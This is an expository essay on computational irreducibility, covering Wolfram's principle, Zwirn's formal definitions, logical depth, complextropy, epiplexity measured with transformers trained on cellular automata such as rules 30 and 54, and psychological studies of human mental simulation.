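The first claim is close to the Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can compute anything that any reasonable general method of computation can. Most computer scientists accept that thesis, although it is not a theorem. The second claim goes far beyond what anyone has proved. Cook's result confirms it for rule 110, and many other kinds of system include universal ones, but no one has proved that rule 30 is universal. *Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence*, a critical essay, notes that Wolfram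 states the principle only in words, but grants that the same is true of the Church–Turing thesis. Wolfram describes the discoveries in his book as limited versions of the principle and expects many more to follow.

It is also hard to test whether a system is "obviously simple". Wolfram counts rule 90 among his exceptions because its pattern is nested, but the nesting is easy to see only when the rule starts from a simple initial condition. Someone who saw only the pattern from a random initial condition would probably have judged the rule irreducible.

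The inference about speed has a more serious gap, because universality concerns which computations a system can perform, not how quickly it gets a result. Two programs on the same computer can get the same result at very different speeds. To add the numbers from 1 to n, one program might add them one at a time, while another calculates n(n + 1)/2. The faster program doesn't need a more powerful computer. So even if the principle is true, it doesn't follow that a system has no shortcut.

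In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram offers a prize for determining whether finding the nth cell of rule 30's centre column takes at least order n effort. Running the rule step by step takes about n²/2 uses of the rule table, so even a proof that order n effort is necessary would leave a wide gap between that minimum and the direct method. In May 2026, Elementary CA Zoo's reference page *Elementary CAs · Rule 30 · randomness · pseudorandom number generation* still listed all three prize questions as unproved.

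Zenil and colleagues observe that Wolfram does not seem to take a position on whether irreducible systems have no shortcut or merely none that anyone can find. They favour reading the principle as a claim about knowledge. The difference matters in practice because a new algorithm can overturn the second kind of claim but not the first.

### What counts as the same steps

A system is usually called computationally irreducible, informally, if one cannot reach step n without going through the steps before it. Almost no system meets this definition literally. For example, a program can compute step 1,000 of rule 30 without writing any of rule 30's earlier rows. It runs rule 135, which is rule 30 with 0s and 1s exchanged, starting from a single 0 in a row of 1s, and then exchanges the digits in the last row. Nobody would call this a shortcut, because the program still computes every step of rule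 135.

Reducibility could be defined by computation time alone, regardless of the route. In *The Slowdown Theorem*, Gorard (2018) calls a computation reducible if another machine of the same type gets the same value in fewer steps. But a machine that already contains the answer to one particular question can just print it, so the definition has to require a single program that works for every n. It also has to ignore constant factors, because a program with a larger table can always take two or ten steps at once.

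Gorard's theorem holds that some physical systems are irreducible. The proof uses a hypothetical machine that runs a forecast of its own behaviour and then does the opposite, so the forecast must be wrong. This is a good argument that no forecaster can predict every system. It is a weaker argument that there is a particular system no forecaster can predict, because the machine only contradicts the forecast it contains. A separate forecaster could still predict the machine's behaviour correctly.

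Zwirn and Delahaye wanted a definition that covers both the time and the route, while allowing harmless detours like the one through rule 135. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, gives an improved version. Let f(n) be the state after n steps, or any other function of whole numbers that a program can compute. The definition has four parts:

1. A listing program writes f(1), f(2) and so on in order until it reaches f(n).
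2. An approximation of a listing program writes notes r₁, r₂, …, rₙ instead. A fixed conversion program must be able to turn each note rᵢ into f(i) quickly.
3. "Quickly" means in time of order T(i)/i at most, where T(i) is the time that the fastest program of any kind needs to find f(i).
4. The function f is strongly irreducible if every program that computes it works through such notes for every n. It is irreducible if every program does so for infinitely many n.

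T(i)/i is the average time per step. If no program computes rule 30 faster than running it step by step, T(n) is of order n², and the conversion may take time of order n, which is enough to go over the row a few times. The program that runs rule 135 therefore counts as an approximation, since swapping the 0s and 1s in a row takes one pass. A program that jumped from step 500 to step 1,000 would keep no record of the steps in between, so if one existed, rule 30 would not be strongly irreducible.

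The weaker form of irreducibility is meant to cover functions such as one that equals 1 for every even n and follows a strongly irreducible function for odd n. Half of this function's values are trivial to compute, but it would be strange to call it reducible.

The original 2011 version required the conversion time to grow more slowly than the average time per step. For rule 30, this would mean more slowly than n, which no conversion program could achieve because writing down row n alone takes 2n + 1 steps. Zwirn relaxed the condition for this reason, after Serge Grigorieff gave him a counterexample to an earlier draft.

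### What the theorem establishes

The main theorem is that if f is strongly irreducible, no program can compute f(n) faster than the fastest listing program by more than a constant factor. By definition, any program that computes such a function writes notes for all the steps up to n. Running the conversion program after each note and writing down the result gives a listing program. The n conversions together take at most a constant multiple of the original running time. Since the new program can't be faster than the fastest listing program, the original can't be faster by more than a constant factor.

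The definition of irreducibility already assumes most of what is hard to establish, since it requires every possible program to follow nearly the same path. The theorem shows that this requirement would rule out shortcuts in time, but not that any system meets it. According to Zwirn's *Explaining Emergence* (2023), proving that even one irreducible function exists in this sense is still an open problem.

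Zwirn also considers only functions that have a fastest program, ignoring constant factors. Manuel Blum proved in the 1960s that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them there is a much faster one. Mathematicians constructed those problems to have this property, and Zwirn reports a widespread belief that no natural problem has it.

Some proposed examples of irreducibility look doubtful. Zwirn and Delahaye's list of candidates included 2ⁿ in decimal notation, but repeated squaring computes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ with nine squarings and five other multiplications, skipping most of the powers in between. Zwirn makes the same point about 3ⁿ in his later paper. Rules 30 and 110 remain candidates.

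Another of Zwirn's candidates is Langton's ant, which walks on a grid of black and white squares. At each step it turns right on a black square or left on a white one, changes the square's colour and moves forward. Starting from a white grid, it wanders irregularly for about 10,000 steps, then builds a straight road by repeating the same 104 steps. A program can store the irregular part and use division by 104 to find any later position, so the ant's walk from a white grid is reducible under Zwirn's definition. This does not settle whether a general shortcut exists for all starting grids.

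### Chaos, undecidability and randomness

Chaos is one of three other obstacles to prediction that are easy to confuse with irreducibility. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting state grow. Wolfram stresses that irreducibility would be a problem even for someone who knew the starting state perfectly.

A system can be chaotic and still have a formula, as in this well-known example:

$$x_{n+1}=4x_n(1-x_n),\qquad x_0=\sin^2\theta \;\Rightarrow\; x_n=\sin^2(2^n\theta)$$

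The formula gives any later value directly, but an error in θ doubles at every step and is about a billion times larger after 30 steps. Similarly, if someone misreads one starting cell of Rule 90, 1,024 cells are wrong after 1,023 steps, though only two are wrong after 1,024 steps. When Rule 30 starts from a single 1, the start is known exactly, so there is no error to grow, but all the known methods of predicting it are slow.

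A question is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. The standard example is whether a given program will ever halt. Another comes from the Game of Life, a grid in which a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are. Zwirn notes that no algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will eventually die out. The difficulty is that "eventually" sets no limit on the number of steps. Running the rules for 1,000 steps gives the state at step 1,000, and the same is true of rule 30 and rule 110. Such finite questions about irreducible systems can always be answered with enough computation.

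A calculation that always ends may still have no upper limit to the number of steps it can require. Multiplying two numbers, for example, takes more steps as the numbers get longer. So Gorard is wrong to infer that some measurements in physics are undecidable because there is no upper limit to the number of steps they may require.

Questions about a random sequence, meaning one with high Kolmogorov complexity, can take little computation to answer. A reader can immediately look up flip number 700,000 in a file of a million coin flips, but nobody knows a fast way to find cell number 700,000 of rule 30's centre column.

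Zwirn and Delahaye considered defining irreducibility by Kolmogorov complexity, requiring the complexity of row n to exceed that of the number n by at least a constant. They rejected this definition because rows can meet such a condition and still be trivial to predict. Under rule 254, for example, a single 1 grows into a solid block that gains one cell on each side at every step. Describing the block takes about as many bits as describing n.

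### Logical depth

In 1988 Charles Bennett (not the Bennett who wrote *Is Complexity an Illusion?*) proposed logical depth, the running time of a string's shortest or nearly shortest program. As a formula, it is

$$\mathrm{depth}_c(x)=\min\{t(r) : U(r)=x,\ \ell(r)\le K(x)+c\}$$

Here t(r) is the running time of program r, and c is the number of bits by which r may exceed the shortest program. The extra bits are needed because a program one bit longer than the shortest might be much faster, and it would be odd to ignore it.

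A string of a million 0s is shallow because its shortest program is a loop that takes little longer to run than printing the 0s. A million coin flips are also shallow, since their shortest program has to contain nearly all the flips and only needs to copy them out. Kolmogorov complexity puts these two strings at opposite extremes, but neither takes much computation to produce from its shortest program.

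The first million cells of rule 30's centre column may be deep. A program of a few thousand bits can print them by running the rule step by step, which takes about 500 billion lookups in the rule's table. A program that contained the million cells would be much faster, but depth counts only short programs, and this one is far too long. If no short program is substantially faster than running the rule, the depth is around 500,000 times the length of the string. Nobody has proved that no such program exists, and no algorithm can compute the depth of every string.

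A more extreme example is the string whose nth digit records whether the nth Turing machine halts. A program can compute the first million digits if it is given the number of the first million machines that halt, which takes about 20 bits. It runs all million machines in parallel until that many have stopped. The program is short, but the last of these machines may take an enormous amount of time to halt.

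Bennett also showed that a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow string into a deep one. An object's depth is therefore evidence of a long computation in its past, while its length and irregularity are not.

Zwirn and Delahaye also rejected defining an irreducible automaton as one whose rows become deeper and deeper. A function whose values are only 0 and 1 never produces a deep value, since "print 0" and "print 1" are both short and fast, but finding out which to print for a given n may take a long time. Depth also allows a different program for each row, while irreducibility is a claim about any single program that has to handle every row.

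### What irreducibility leaves open

If rule 30 is strongly irreducible, no program can produce the full row at step n, for every n, in substantially less time than running the rule takes. A faster program might still predict part of the row or approximate it.

An observer can forecast the frequency of ones in the centre column of rule 30 without predicting each cell. Wolfram counted 500,025,038 ones among the first billion cells, which is 25,038 more than half. A fair coin tossed a billion times would miss an even split by at least that much about one time in nine, so a forecast of one half has worked well so far, although nobody has proved that the proportion tends to exactly one half. In some automata that look irreducible, an observer can also predict blocks of cells without predicting each cell.

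Even some individual cells of rule 30 are easy to find. Let $d_k(t)$ be the cell k places in from the right edge of the pattern at step t. The edge moves one place to the right at each step, so the rule becomes

$$d_k(t+1)=d_k(t)+\max\{d_{k-1}(t),\,d_{k-2}(t)\}\pmod 2$$

Each diagonal line of cells therefore depends only on itself and the two lines outside it. If those two repeat, this one must also repeat, with the same period or twice that. The edge is always 1. The next two diagonals alternate between 0 and 1, and the one after that repeats 0, 0, 1, 1. Since one trillion is divisible by four, the cell three places in from the edge at step one trillion is 0.

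*Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* (2023) takes this kind of regularity much further, computing the 121 rightmost nonblank diagonals up to row 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion. However, the centre cell is t places in from the edge at step t, so a forecaster using this method would have to work through t diagonals to reach it, which eliminates the saving.

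## What an observer with limited computing power can learn

An observer limited to a few million operations cannot use the short program for rule 30 to generate the first million cells of its centre column, and may as well treat those cells as coin flips. One can set a limit on computation and then look for the shortest description that stays within it, rather than measuring program length and running time separately, as Kolmogorov complexity and logical depth do.

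### Milk in coffee

Coffee and milk start as separate layers in a cup and end as a uniform brown liquid. The entropy rises throughout, but the cup looks most complicated halfway through, when tendrils of milk wind through the coffee. At a conference in 2011, the physicist Sean Carroll asked what quantity rises and then falls like this. In *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed an answer that depends on a limit on computing time.

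Without a limit on how long a program can run, a deterministic cup of coffee never becomes complicated. A program can contain the starting state, the rule of motion and the number of steps t. Only t changes as the coffee mixes, and it takes few bits to write down. Sophistication stays just as low. It also stays low when the stirring is random, because an equally short program can describe the set of all states the cup could have reached after t steps, and the actual state is almost always a typical member of that set.

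Aaronson called his own quantity "complextropy". Let x be a string of n bits that records the state of the cup, for example as a grid of black and white pixels. Its complextropy is the length of the shortest program for which two things hold:

1. Within about n log n steps, the program draws a nearly uniform random sample from some set S that contains x.
2. No program that also runs within n log n steps can use such samples to describe x in substantially fewer than log₂|S| bits.

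The first time limit stops the program from simulating the mixing from the start. The second is needed because a fast program can only sample from roughly the right set. An analyst with unlimited time could find the small discrepancies and use them to shorten the description of x, and complextropy would probably keep rising after the coffee had finished mixing.

Halfway through, the sampling program has to contain the irregular outlines of the tendrils, which may take many bits. At the start and the end there are no outlines to record. Aaronson therefore conjectured that complextropy rises and then falls, but had no proof. He thought logical depth would not behave this way, because a program that contains the outlines can fill in the pixels quickly.

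Carroll replied that he would first merge all the microscopic states that look the same to us, which is a form of coarse-graining. Aaronson could not find a satisfactory formal definition of those merged states. The time limit in his definition serves the same purpose, since it rules out descriptions based on regularities that nobody could notice in practice.

### Error against running time

We can also measure how forecasts improve as the observer's computing time increases. Suppose an automaton with N cells runs for T steps, and we find the best forecaster for each limit on computing time. The forecaster's error is the number of extra bits needed to encode the outcome using its forecasts instead of the true probabilities. A forecaster with time for about NT operations can run the automaton itself, so its error is zero.

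If the automaton only alternates between two rows, the error falls to zero almost immediately. If no faster method can distinguish its output from random, the error stays high until the running time is close to NT and then drops. The history of life on Earth would presumably give a curve with several drops. A rough simulation of chemistry predicts a little, a forecaster with more time can account for natural selection, and one with still more time can follow the behaviour of individual animals. One could define complexity as how widely these drops are spread across running times. The alternating automaton and the random-looking one would then both be simple, because each has a single drop.

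Under this definition, a forecaster could store the entire history and read it out with zero error and a very short running time. The definition therefore also has to include the forecaster's length.

### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

In January 2026, Marc Finzi and colleagues combined the two costs in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Their definition is a two-part code with a deadline. Let X be a source that produces strings of n bits with certain probabilities, and let 𝒫_T be the set of programs that can do two things within T steps: state the probability of any given string, and draw a random string with those probabilities. The best program is

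$$P^*=\arg\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_T}\left\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits. The second term is the average number of bits needed to record what the source actually produced, given the program's probabilities. If several programs tie, the shortest one wins. The two parts of the minimum have separate names:

$$S_T(X)=|P^*|,\qquad H_T(X)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P^*(X)}\right]$$

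Epiplexity (S_T) is the structure that an observer with time T can learn. Time-bounded entropy (H_T) is the part that remains unpredictable to that observer.

For n fair coin flips, the best program gives every string the same probability. This program is very short, so epiplexity is close to zero. Time-bounded entropy is about n bits. A source that produces either 010101… or 101010…, with equal probability, also has a short program, but its time-bounded entropy is only about one bit, enough to record which string appeared. Both sources have little structure to learn, even though the coin flips are unpredictable and the alternating strings are almost completely predictable.

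More time can never increase the sum of the two parts, because a program that finishes within a short time limit also finishes within a longer one. Either part alone can increase or decrease.

When the data are a training set, X stands for the entire set. Epiplexity then typically grows with the amount of data, for the same reason that a longer run of coin flips justifies stating the coin's bias more precisely. For tasks such as predicting a later row of an automaton from an earlier one, a conditional version of epiplexity counts only the program that predicts the answer from the input.

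### Randomness from a short seed

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits. No polynomial-time test, one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of k, can tell the output from real coin flips with more than a negligible advantage ε(k). Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but much of modern cryptography assumes they do.

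Suppose a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The output's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, because there are only 2²⁵⁶ seeds. The generator and the seed together form a short, fast program for the output, so time-limited Kolmogorov complexity, which Aaronson suggested as a measure of entropy, is also low. But an observer who doesn't have the seed cannot tell the output from a million coin flips.

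Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy agree with this observer. For every polynomial time limit, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* proves that

$$n-2-n\varepsilon(k)<H_{\text{Poly}}\le n+c,\qquad S_{\text{Poly}}\le c+n\varepsilon(k)$$

where c is a constant. The output is almost entirely random to the observer and contains almost nothing to learn.

The proof turns any fast model that compresses the generator's output into a test that tells this output from truly random strings. If a fast model P describes some strings in at least t bits fewer than n, it must give each of them a probability of at least 2^−(n−t). Since probabilities add up to 1, there can be at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ such strings, so a truly random string is among them with a probability of at most 2⁻ᵗ. For the generator's output, this probability can be higher by at most ε(k), because otherwise checking the model's probabilities would distinguish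 the output from random strings. Adding up these limits for every t from 1 to n shows that the model saves at most about 1 + nε(k) bits on average. The trivial model that treats all strings as equally likely needs n + c bits in total, including its program. The best model needs no more than that, so its program can be only a few bits long.

The observer cannot use the generator itself as the model, because a model must be able to compute the probability of any given string as well as draw samples. The generator can draw samples by picking a random seed and running. Computing a string's probability, however, requires finding which of the 2²⁵⁶ seeds produce it, and if the generator is secure, there is no fast way to do this.

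A deterministic program can therefore increase time-bounded entropy by nearly n − k bits, whereas it can never increase Shannon entropy. The theorem doesn't apply to rule 30, because nobody has proved that it is a pseudorandom generator in this sense.

The theoretical results are much weaker for sources with a lot of structure. If one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, then the epiplexity of some sources grows at least in proportion to log n. For a million bits, log₂ n is only about 20. The proof also doesn't identify any particular source, so the evidence for large amounts of learnable structure comes from experiments.

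### Three rules and one task

In the first of these experiments, the researchers trained neural networks to predict cellular automata. Each example gave the network a row of 64 cells, and the network had to predict the row 48 steps later. Every automaton ran for 1,000 steps before the example began, because the patterns that follow a random start are untypical. The networks were transformers, the type used in large language models, with one to nine layers. The researchers estimated epiplexity and time-bounded entropy for 100 million tokens, the symbols that a network reads and writes one at a time, counting only the output rows.

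| Rule | Average error during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | soon falls to its minimum | low | low |
| 30 | does not fall | near the maximum | close to zero |
| 54 | keeps falling slowly | medium | high |

Rule 15 has a shortcut, so the network only has to copy the cell 48 places to the left. Under rule 54, a cell changes its value if at least one of its neighbours is 1, and otherwise keeps it. Its rule table differs from rule 30's in only two of the eight entries. All three rules have equally short descriptions and were run for the same number of steps, but the networks had almost nothing to learn from rule 15, could learn almost nothing from rule 30, and had a great deal to learn from rule 54.

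However, the result for rule 30 does not fit the formal definition. Running the rule for 48 steps on 64 cells takes 3,072 table lookups. The smallest network in the experiment had one layer of width 16, which in a standard transformer means about 3,000 weights. It uses every weight for each cell, so predicting one row takes roughly 400,000 operations. A handwritten program for rule 30 would make no errors and run faster than this network, so it would fit any budget that the network fits. The true time-bounded entropy at that budget is therefore zero instead of nearly maximal.

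The measurements therefore describe what transformers learn through ordinary training, not what the best program could do in the same time. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* lists the restriction to one architecture and training method as a source of error, but says such errors should usually leave the main results unchanged. For rule 30, however, the error reverses the result. The experiment makes sense under a narrower definition, which the paper also allows, that replaces the set of all fast programs with the networks that a given training method can reach.

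### Why a weaker observer may need a longer theory

Suppose several observers have to predict 100 million cells of rule 30, each eight steps ahead, from random starting rows. A cell's value after eight steps depends on 17 starting cells. Working it out step by step takes 15 + 13 + … + 1 = 64 applications of the rule. An observer with time for only one look-up per cell needs a ready-made table that lists the answer for all 2¹⁷ = 131,072 arrangements of the starting cells. An observer without time to look at the starting row can only guess.

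| Time per cell | Best theory | Length of theory | Bits for the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No look at the starting row | even odds on every cell | about 0 bits | 100 million |
| One look-up | table for eight steps | 131,072 bits | 0 |
| 64 look-ups | rule 30's own table | 8 bits | 0 |

These lengths leave out the instructions for using the tables. As computing power grows, the total keeps falling, but the length of the theory first rises and then falls. The middle observer has to store results that the last one has time to calculate. Each further step of prediction would make the stored table four times as long.

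The best table also depends on the amount of data. With only 100,000 cells to predict, the long table would take more space to write down than it saves. The observer would do better with a shorter table that leaves out the rightmost starting cell, which affects the answer in only one case out of 256.

The same rise and fall appeared when the researchers trained transformers on rule 54, this time run for 64 steps. Some networks had to predict the final row directly. Others, which the researchers called looped, wrote out every fourth row on the way to the final one, working out each from the last one written. These extra rows counted towards both the computing time and the length of the code.

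At low budgets, the direct networks gave the shorter total, and their epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Beyond a certain budget, the looped networks became better, and both the total and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Versions that wrote out only two, four or eight rows never had an advantage, probably because each jump was still too long for writing out the extra rows to be worthwhile.

The likely explanation is that the direct networks learned to recognise gliders (small patterns that travel along the row) and the results of their collisions. A larger budget allowed them to learn more types of glider. The looped networks probably learned to run the rule itself, which takes more time but has a much shorter description. The training results fit this explanation but don't show what the networks computed. The threshold also depends on the training method, since a handwritten simulation would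 need only 4,096 uses of the table per row and would have been within the budget from the start.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* uses this pattern to define emergence. Let Φ be one step of a system with n parts and Φᵏ be k steps, where k can depend on n. Compare an observer with time T₁ to one with a much larger budget T₂. The system is "epiplexity-emergent" if, as n grows,

$$S_{T_1}(\Phi(X)\mid X)-S_{T_2}(\Phi(X)\mid X)=\Theta(1)$$

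$$S_{T_1}(\Phi^k(X)\mid X)-S_{T_2}(\Phi^k(X)\mid X)=\omega(1)$$

The first line means that the two observers need theories of about the same length to predict one step. The second means that to predict many steps, the weaker observer needs a longer theory than the stronger one, and the difference in length grows without limit.

In the Game of Life, for example, both observers can state the rule for one step. The stronger observer can predict many steps by applying the rule repeatedly, while the weaker one needs a catalogue of blocks, oscillators and gliders that gets longer as the board grows. Nobody has proved that the Game of Life satisfies the definition. The experiment with rule 54 cannot prove it for that rule either, because it used only one row length and the definition is about what happens as n increases.

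### Hidden causes and reversed order

A predictor may also need a longer program than the process that produced the data. In one demonstration, rule 30 was run for four steps on 32 cells, and up to five of the starting cells were hidden from the network. Hiding cells hardly lengthens the program that generates the data, but the network has to work out the hidden cells from the part of the output it has already seen, then use them to predict the rest.

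With h hidden cells, the error fell to h bits per row, the lowest possible value. The computation needed to reach it grew exponentially with h, as it would if the network tried all 2ʰ possibilities and eliminated those that didn't fit. Epiplexity also increased with h.

Reversing the order of the data can have a similar effect, even though it leaves Shannon entropy unchanged. In one test, transformers learned to predict eight steps of rule 30 as well as possible, but they did noticeably worse when they had to recover the starting row from the result. In another, networks were trained on records of chess games that gave either the moves first or the final position first. Working out the position from the moves is routine, but guessing the moves from the position takes some understanding of how the game could have gone. The position-first records had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity,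 except at small compute budgets, where the two orders hardly differed.

### Measuring the length of what a network has learned

The storage needed for a trained network's weights greatly overstates how much the network has learned, especially if it is large and has seen little data. The researchers instead estimated the length of a description of its training. For each computing budget, they compared networks of many sizes and picked the one with the smallest total code. The budget covered training and prediction, at about six operations per weight for each training token and two per weight for each predicted token.

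The simpler of their two methods, prequential coding, uses the fall in error during training. Imagine that a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first example with the network's current probabilities, both of them train on it, and they continue with the next. By the end, the receiver has all the examples and the trained network. Subtracting the bits that the examples would cost under the final network leaves an estimate for the network itself:

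$$|P|\approx\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)}-\log_2\frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\right)$$

Z_i is a training example, P_i is the network just before it sees that example, and P_M is the final network. On a graph of the error, this is the area between the curve and its final level. For example, if the error falls in a straight line from 1 bit to 0.4 bits per cell over ten million cells and then stays there, the area is half of 0.6 × 10 million, or three million bits. The area is zero if the error never falls, as with rule 30, and small if it falls at once, as with rule 15.

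*From Entropy to Epiplexity* acknowledges that this method is not rigorous. The method subtracts one upper limit from another, and the difference need not be an upper limit on anything. A program of the estimated length also might not be able to reproduce the network within the time allowed.

The second method, requential coding, avoids both problems by using a teacher and a student. The teacher is a network that trains on the real data. The student trains only on examples that the teacher generates. The sender and the receiver hold identical copies of the student, and the sender has to transmit the teacher's examples. A coding technique does this at a cost close to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

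$$\mathrm{KL}(P^{\text{teacher}}\|P^{\text{student}})=\sum_z P^{\text{teacher}}(z)\log_2\frac{P^{\text{teacher}}(z)}{P^{\text{student}}(z)}$$

Suppose the teacher has learned that a coin lands heads nine times in ten, while the student still assigns equal odds to heads and tails. The divergence is 0.53 bits per flip. Transmitting a flip using the student's probabilities would take 1 bit, and the other 0.47 bits are the entropy of the biased coin. The method therefore counts what the student has yet to learn and leaves out the randomness of the examples. The receiver can repeat the student's training exactly, so the sum of the divergences over all steps is the length of an actual description of the student, apart from small overheads.

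Requential coding is typically two to ten times slower than prequential coding. Prequential estimates were usually several times larger than requential ones, but the two methods mostly ranked datasets in a similar order. The researchers therefore recommend prequential coding for rough comparisons, particularly when someone already has the error curve from an expensive training run.

Even a rigorous description of one network does not give the exact epiplexity. A better program might have a shorter or longer model part, so only the total is a reliable upper limit. The handwritten program for rule 30 shows how much a better model can change the division between structure and randomness.

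### Whether the structure is useful

Epiplexity counts everything a model has learned, whether or not it helps with a later task. Networks trained on each of the two versions of the chess records were then trained further on two new tasks. Those that had seen the final position first had learned more structure. They were much better than the others at judging which side was ahead, but about as good at solving chess puzzles.

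*From Entropy to Epiplexity* also compares text, chess games and small images at the same computing budget. Text had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest, even though the images contained the most information in total. More than 99 per cent of the images' information was random detail, such as the exact brightness of individual pixels. This ranking fits the observation that training on text improves performance on a wider range of other tasks than training on images does. But this is a correlation across a few kinds of data, and the paper states that higher epiplexity does not guarantee better results on any particular task.

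In finance, a trader can learn a lot about a market without learning anything that makes money. *Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) therefore counts only the structure that improves predictions of a chosen quantity, such as next month's return. Its measure takes the model's improvement over a benchmark and subtracts the length of the model's description.

The same work shows that sources with equal entropy can have different epiplexity, and that epiplexity need not grow with computing power. Both results follow from the small example with look-up tables. An observer with one look-up per cell can predict eight steps of rule 30 or rule 15 perfectly, so the remaining entropy is zero for both. But rule 30 requires a table of 131,072 bits, while rule 15 only requires copying the cell eight places to the left. The theory for rule 30 shrinks to eight bits when the observer has time for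 64 look-ups per cell.

Finzi and colleagues had expected epiplexity to grow with computing power in typical cases, and they presented rule 54 as an exception. They assumed that larger networks learn more from each example and that further increases in size or data bring steadily smaller gains. The second assumption fails when an observer suddenly switches to a simpler method. For text or images, they consider such a switch unlikely with realistic amounts of computing power. An observer with vastly more might replace a model of human language with a simulation of the physical world that produced it, but no observer could have enough computing power to do that.

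A third paper from 2026, *Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026), tests a score that takes less computation than epiplexity and can replace it as a training target. A fixed network computes random features of each image, and a linear formula is fitted to predict the trained network's output from those features. The score is high when the formula's weights are large and spread evenly over many independent directions. The paper proves that two networks can have the same score even when one's representation of images allows perfect classification and the other's allows only chance accuracy.

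They also trained networks on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories. When the fixed network saw partly hidden images instead of whole ones, classification accuracy rose from 3.19 to 7.02 per cent. A different training target reduced the error in predicting the trained network's output by 84 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the partly hidden images, but classification accuracy was only 3.30 per cent. These accuracies are low and come from just two training runs per method, at a company that develops such systems. The proof applies to the substitute score and not to epiplexity itself, but anyone who trains a network to maximise that score needs a separate test of whether the result is useful.

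## What a person can simulate mentally

The observers in the previous section had a limited number of operations but, unlike people, never forgot a result or made a slip. Someone who wants the centre cell of rule 30 at step 10 has to consult the rule's table only 60 times if they skip cells that are certain to be 0 or too far away to affect the result. Without paper, they also have to remember 11 cells at step 5. Even if they read the table correctly 99 times in 100, their chance of finishing without a slip is about 55 per cent. With paper they no longer have to remember the cells, but they can still misread the table.

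An experimenter can use people to measure how hard a system is to follow if the experimenter knows how well people can follow simpler systems. Psychologists have mostly studied this ability with gears, pulleys and bouncing balls.

### Moving one part at a time

Mental simulation means holding a model of a system's parts in mind and advancing it step by step. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Intuitive Physics* compares it to a computer game, which tracks objects and computes where they go next. Mary Hegarty's *Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation* (2004) contrasts it with reasoning from statements, such as "interlocking gears turn in opposite directions", and reviews evidence that people use both. In one experiment, Schwartz and Black asked people whether a knob on one gear would fit into a groove on another when the gears turned. People's response times were proportional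 to the angle the gears had to turn, as if they were turning the gears in their heads.

When someone pulls the rope of a pulley system, all its parts move at once, but people imagine them moving one after another. Hegarty found that people took longer to work out the motion of the middle pulley than of the upper one, and longer still for the lower one. They looked at the pulley in question and the parts before it in the causal chain, but not at the later parts. *Capacity Limits in Mechanical Reasoning* adds that people with low spatial ability made most of their errors late in the chain.

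Working through a chain in this way requires storing intermediate results. Hegarty wrote a program to test whether limited memory could produce such errors. The program worked out the motion of a system with eight components: two pulleys, five stretches of rope and a weight. Each component in memory had an activation between 0 and 1, and the program could use only those with an activation of at least 0.5. With unlimited memory, it finished in 12 cycles. With total activation capped at 4, it still finished, because older components could fade once nothing depended on them. With a cap of 3, it halted at cycle 8, before it reached the second pulley or the weight.

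Hegarty then added three rules that deleted a component as soon as it was not needed for any further inference, and the program finished with a cap of 3. So two people might differ in how much they can store, or only in how well they discard what they no longer need. In an experiment by Hegarty and Steinhoff, people with low spatial ability made fewer errors if they made notes on the diagrams, although only about half of the participants who were allowed to make notes did so.

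More recent work, *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (Balaban and Ullman, 2025), suggests people can move only one imagined object at a time. In nine experiments, a total of 313 participants watched animations of bouncing balls that vanished, and were asked to continue the motion in their minds. Participants were good at judging when a single ball would land. With two balls, a model that moves one and then the other fitted their answers much better than a model that moves both together. Balaban and Ullman had expected a limit of three or four objects, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025). Offering money for correct answers made no difference. Participants did slightly better when the two balls moved in tandem, and much better when both stayed visible.

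People can follow more objects when they can see them. *Object speed and distractor number affect performance but not attentional allocation* reports a limit of eight or nine objects at slow speeds, which drops to one at high speeds. Hegarty's limits of three and four are consistent with Balaban and Ullman's limit of one, because hers concern how much someone can store, while theirs concerns how much someone can imagine moving at once. Her pulley experiments also suggest that people imagine moving one part at a time.

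Mental simulation is much slower than the system itself when many parts change at once. In the cellular automaton rule 30, all the cells in a row update in one step, but a person has to update them one after another while remembering the old row.

### When people stop simulating

People often find a way around these limits. Hegarty describes how Schwartz and Black gave people chains of gears. The participants imagined each gear turning at first, then noticed that neighbouring gears always turn in opposite directions and used that rule instead. With the rule, a person can tell at once that if the first gear turns clockwise, so does every odd-numbered gear, including number 999. Rule 15, which gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's value, allows the same kind of shortcut.

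In Schwartz and Black's experiments with the knob and the groove, people also stopped mentally rotating the gears after learning an analytic method, or when they saw a schematic diagram instead of a realistic picture. The gears were the same, but the time people took to answer no longer depended on the angle in the same way.

Rules of thumb can also give wrong answers. *Understanding the link between spatial skills and mechanical reasoning* (Munoz Rubke et al., 2025) gives the example that two pulleys joined by an uncrossed belt turn in the same direction. Someone who remembers only that belts make pulleys turn the same way will be wrong when the belt is crossed. The rule for gears also gives an answer for three gears that all touch one another, although such gears cannot turn. Schwartz and Black proposed that people simulate when they have no rule or when their rules are too narrow.

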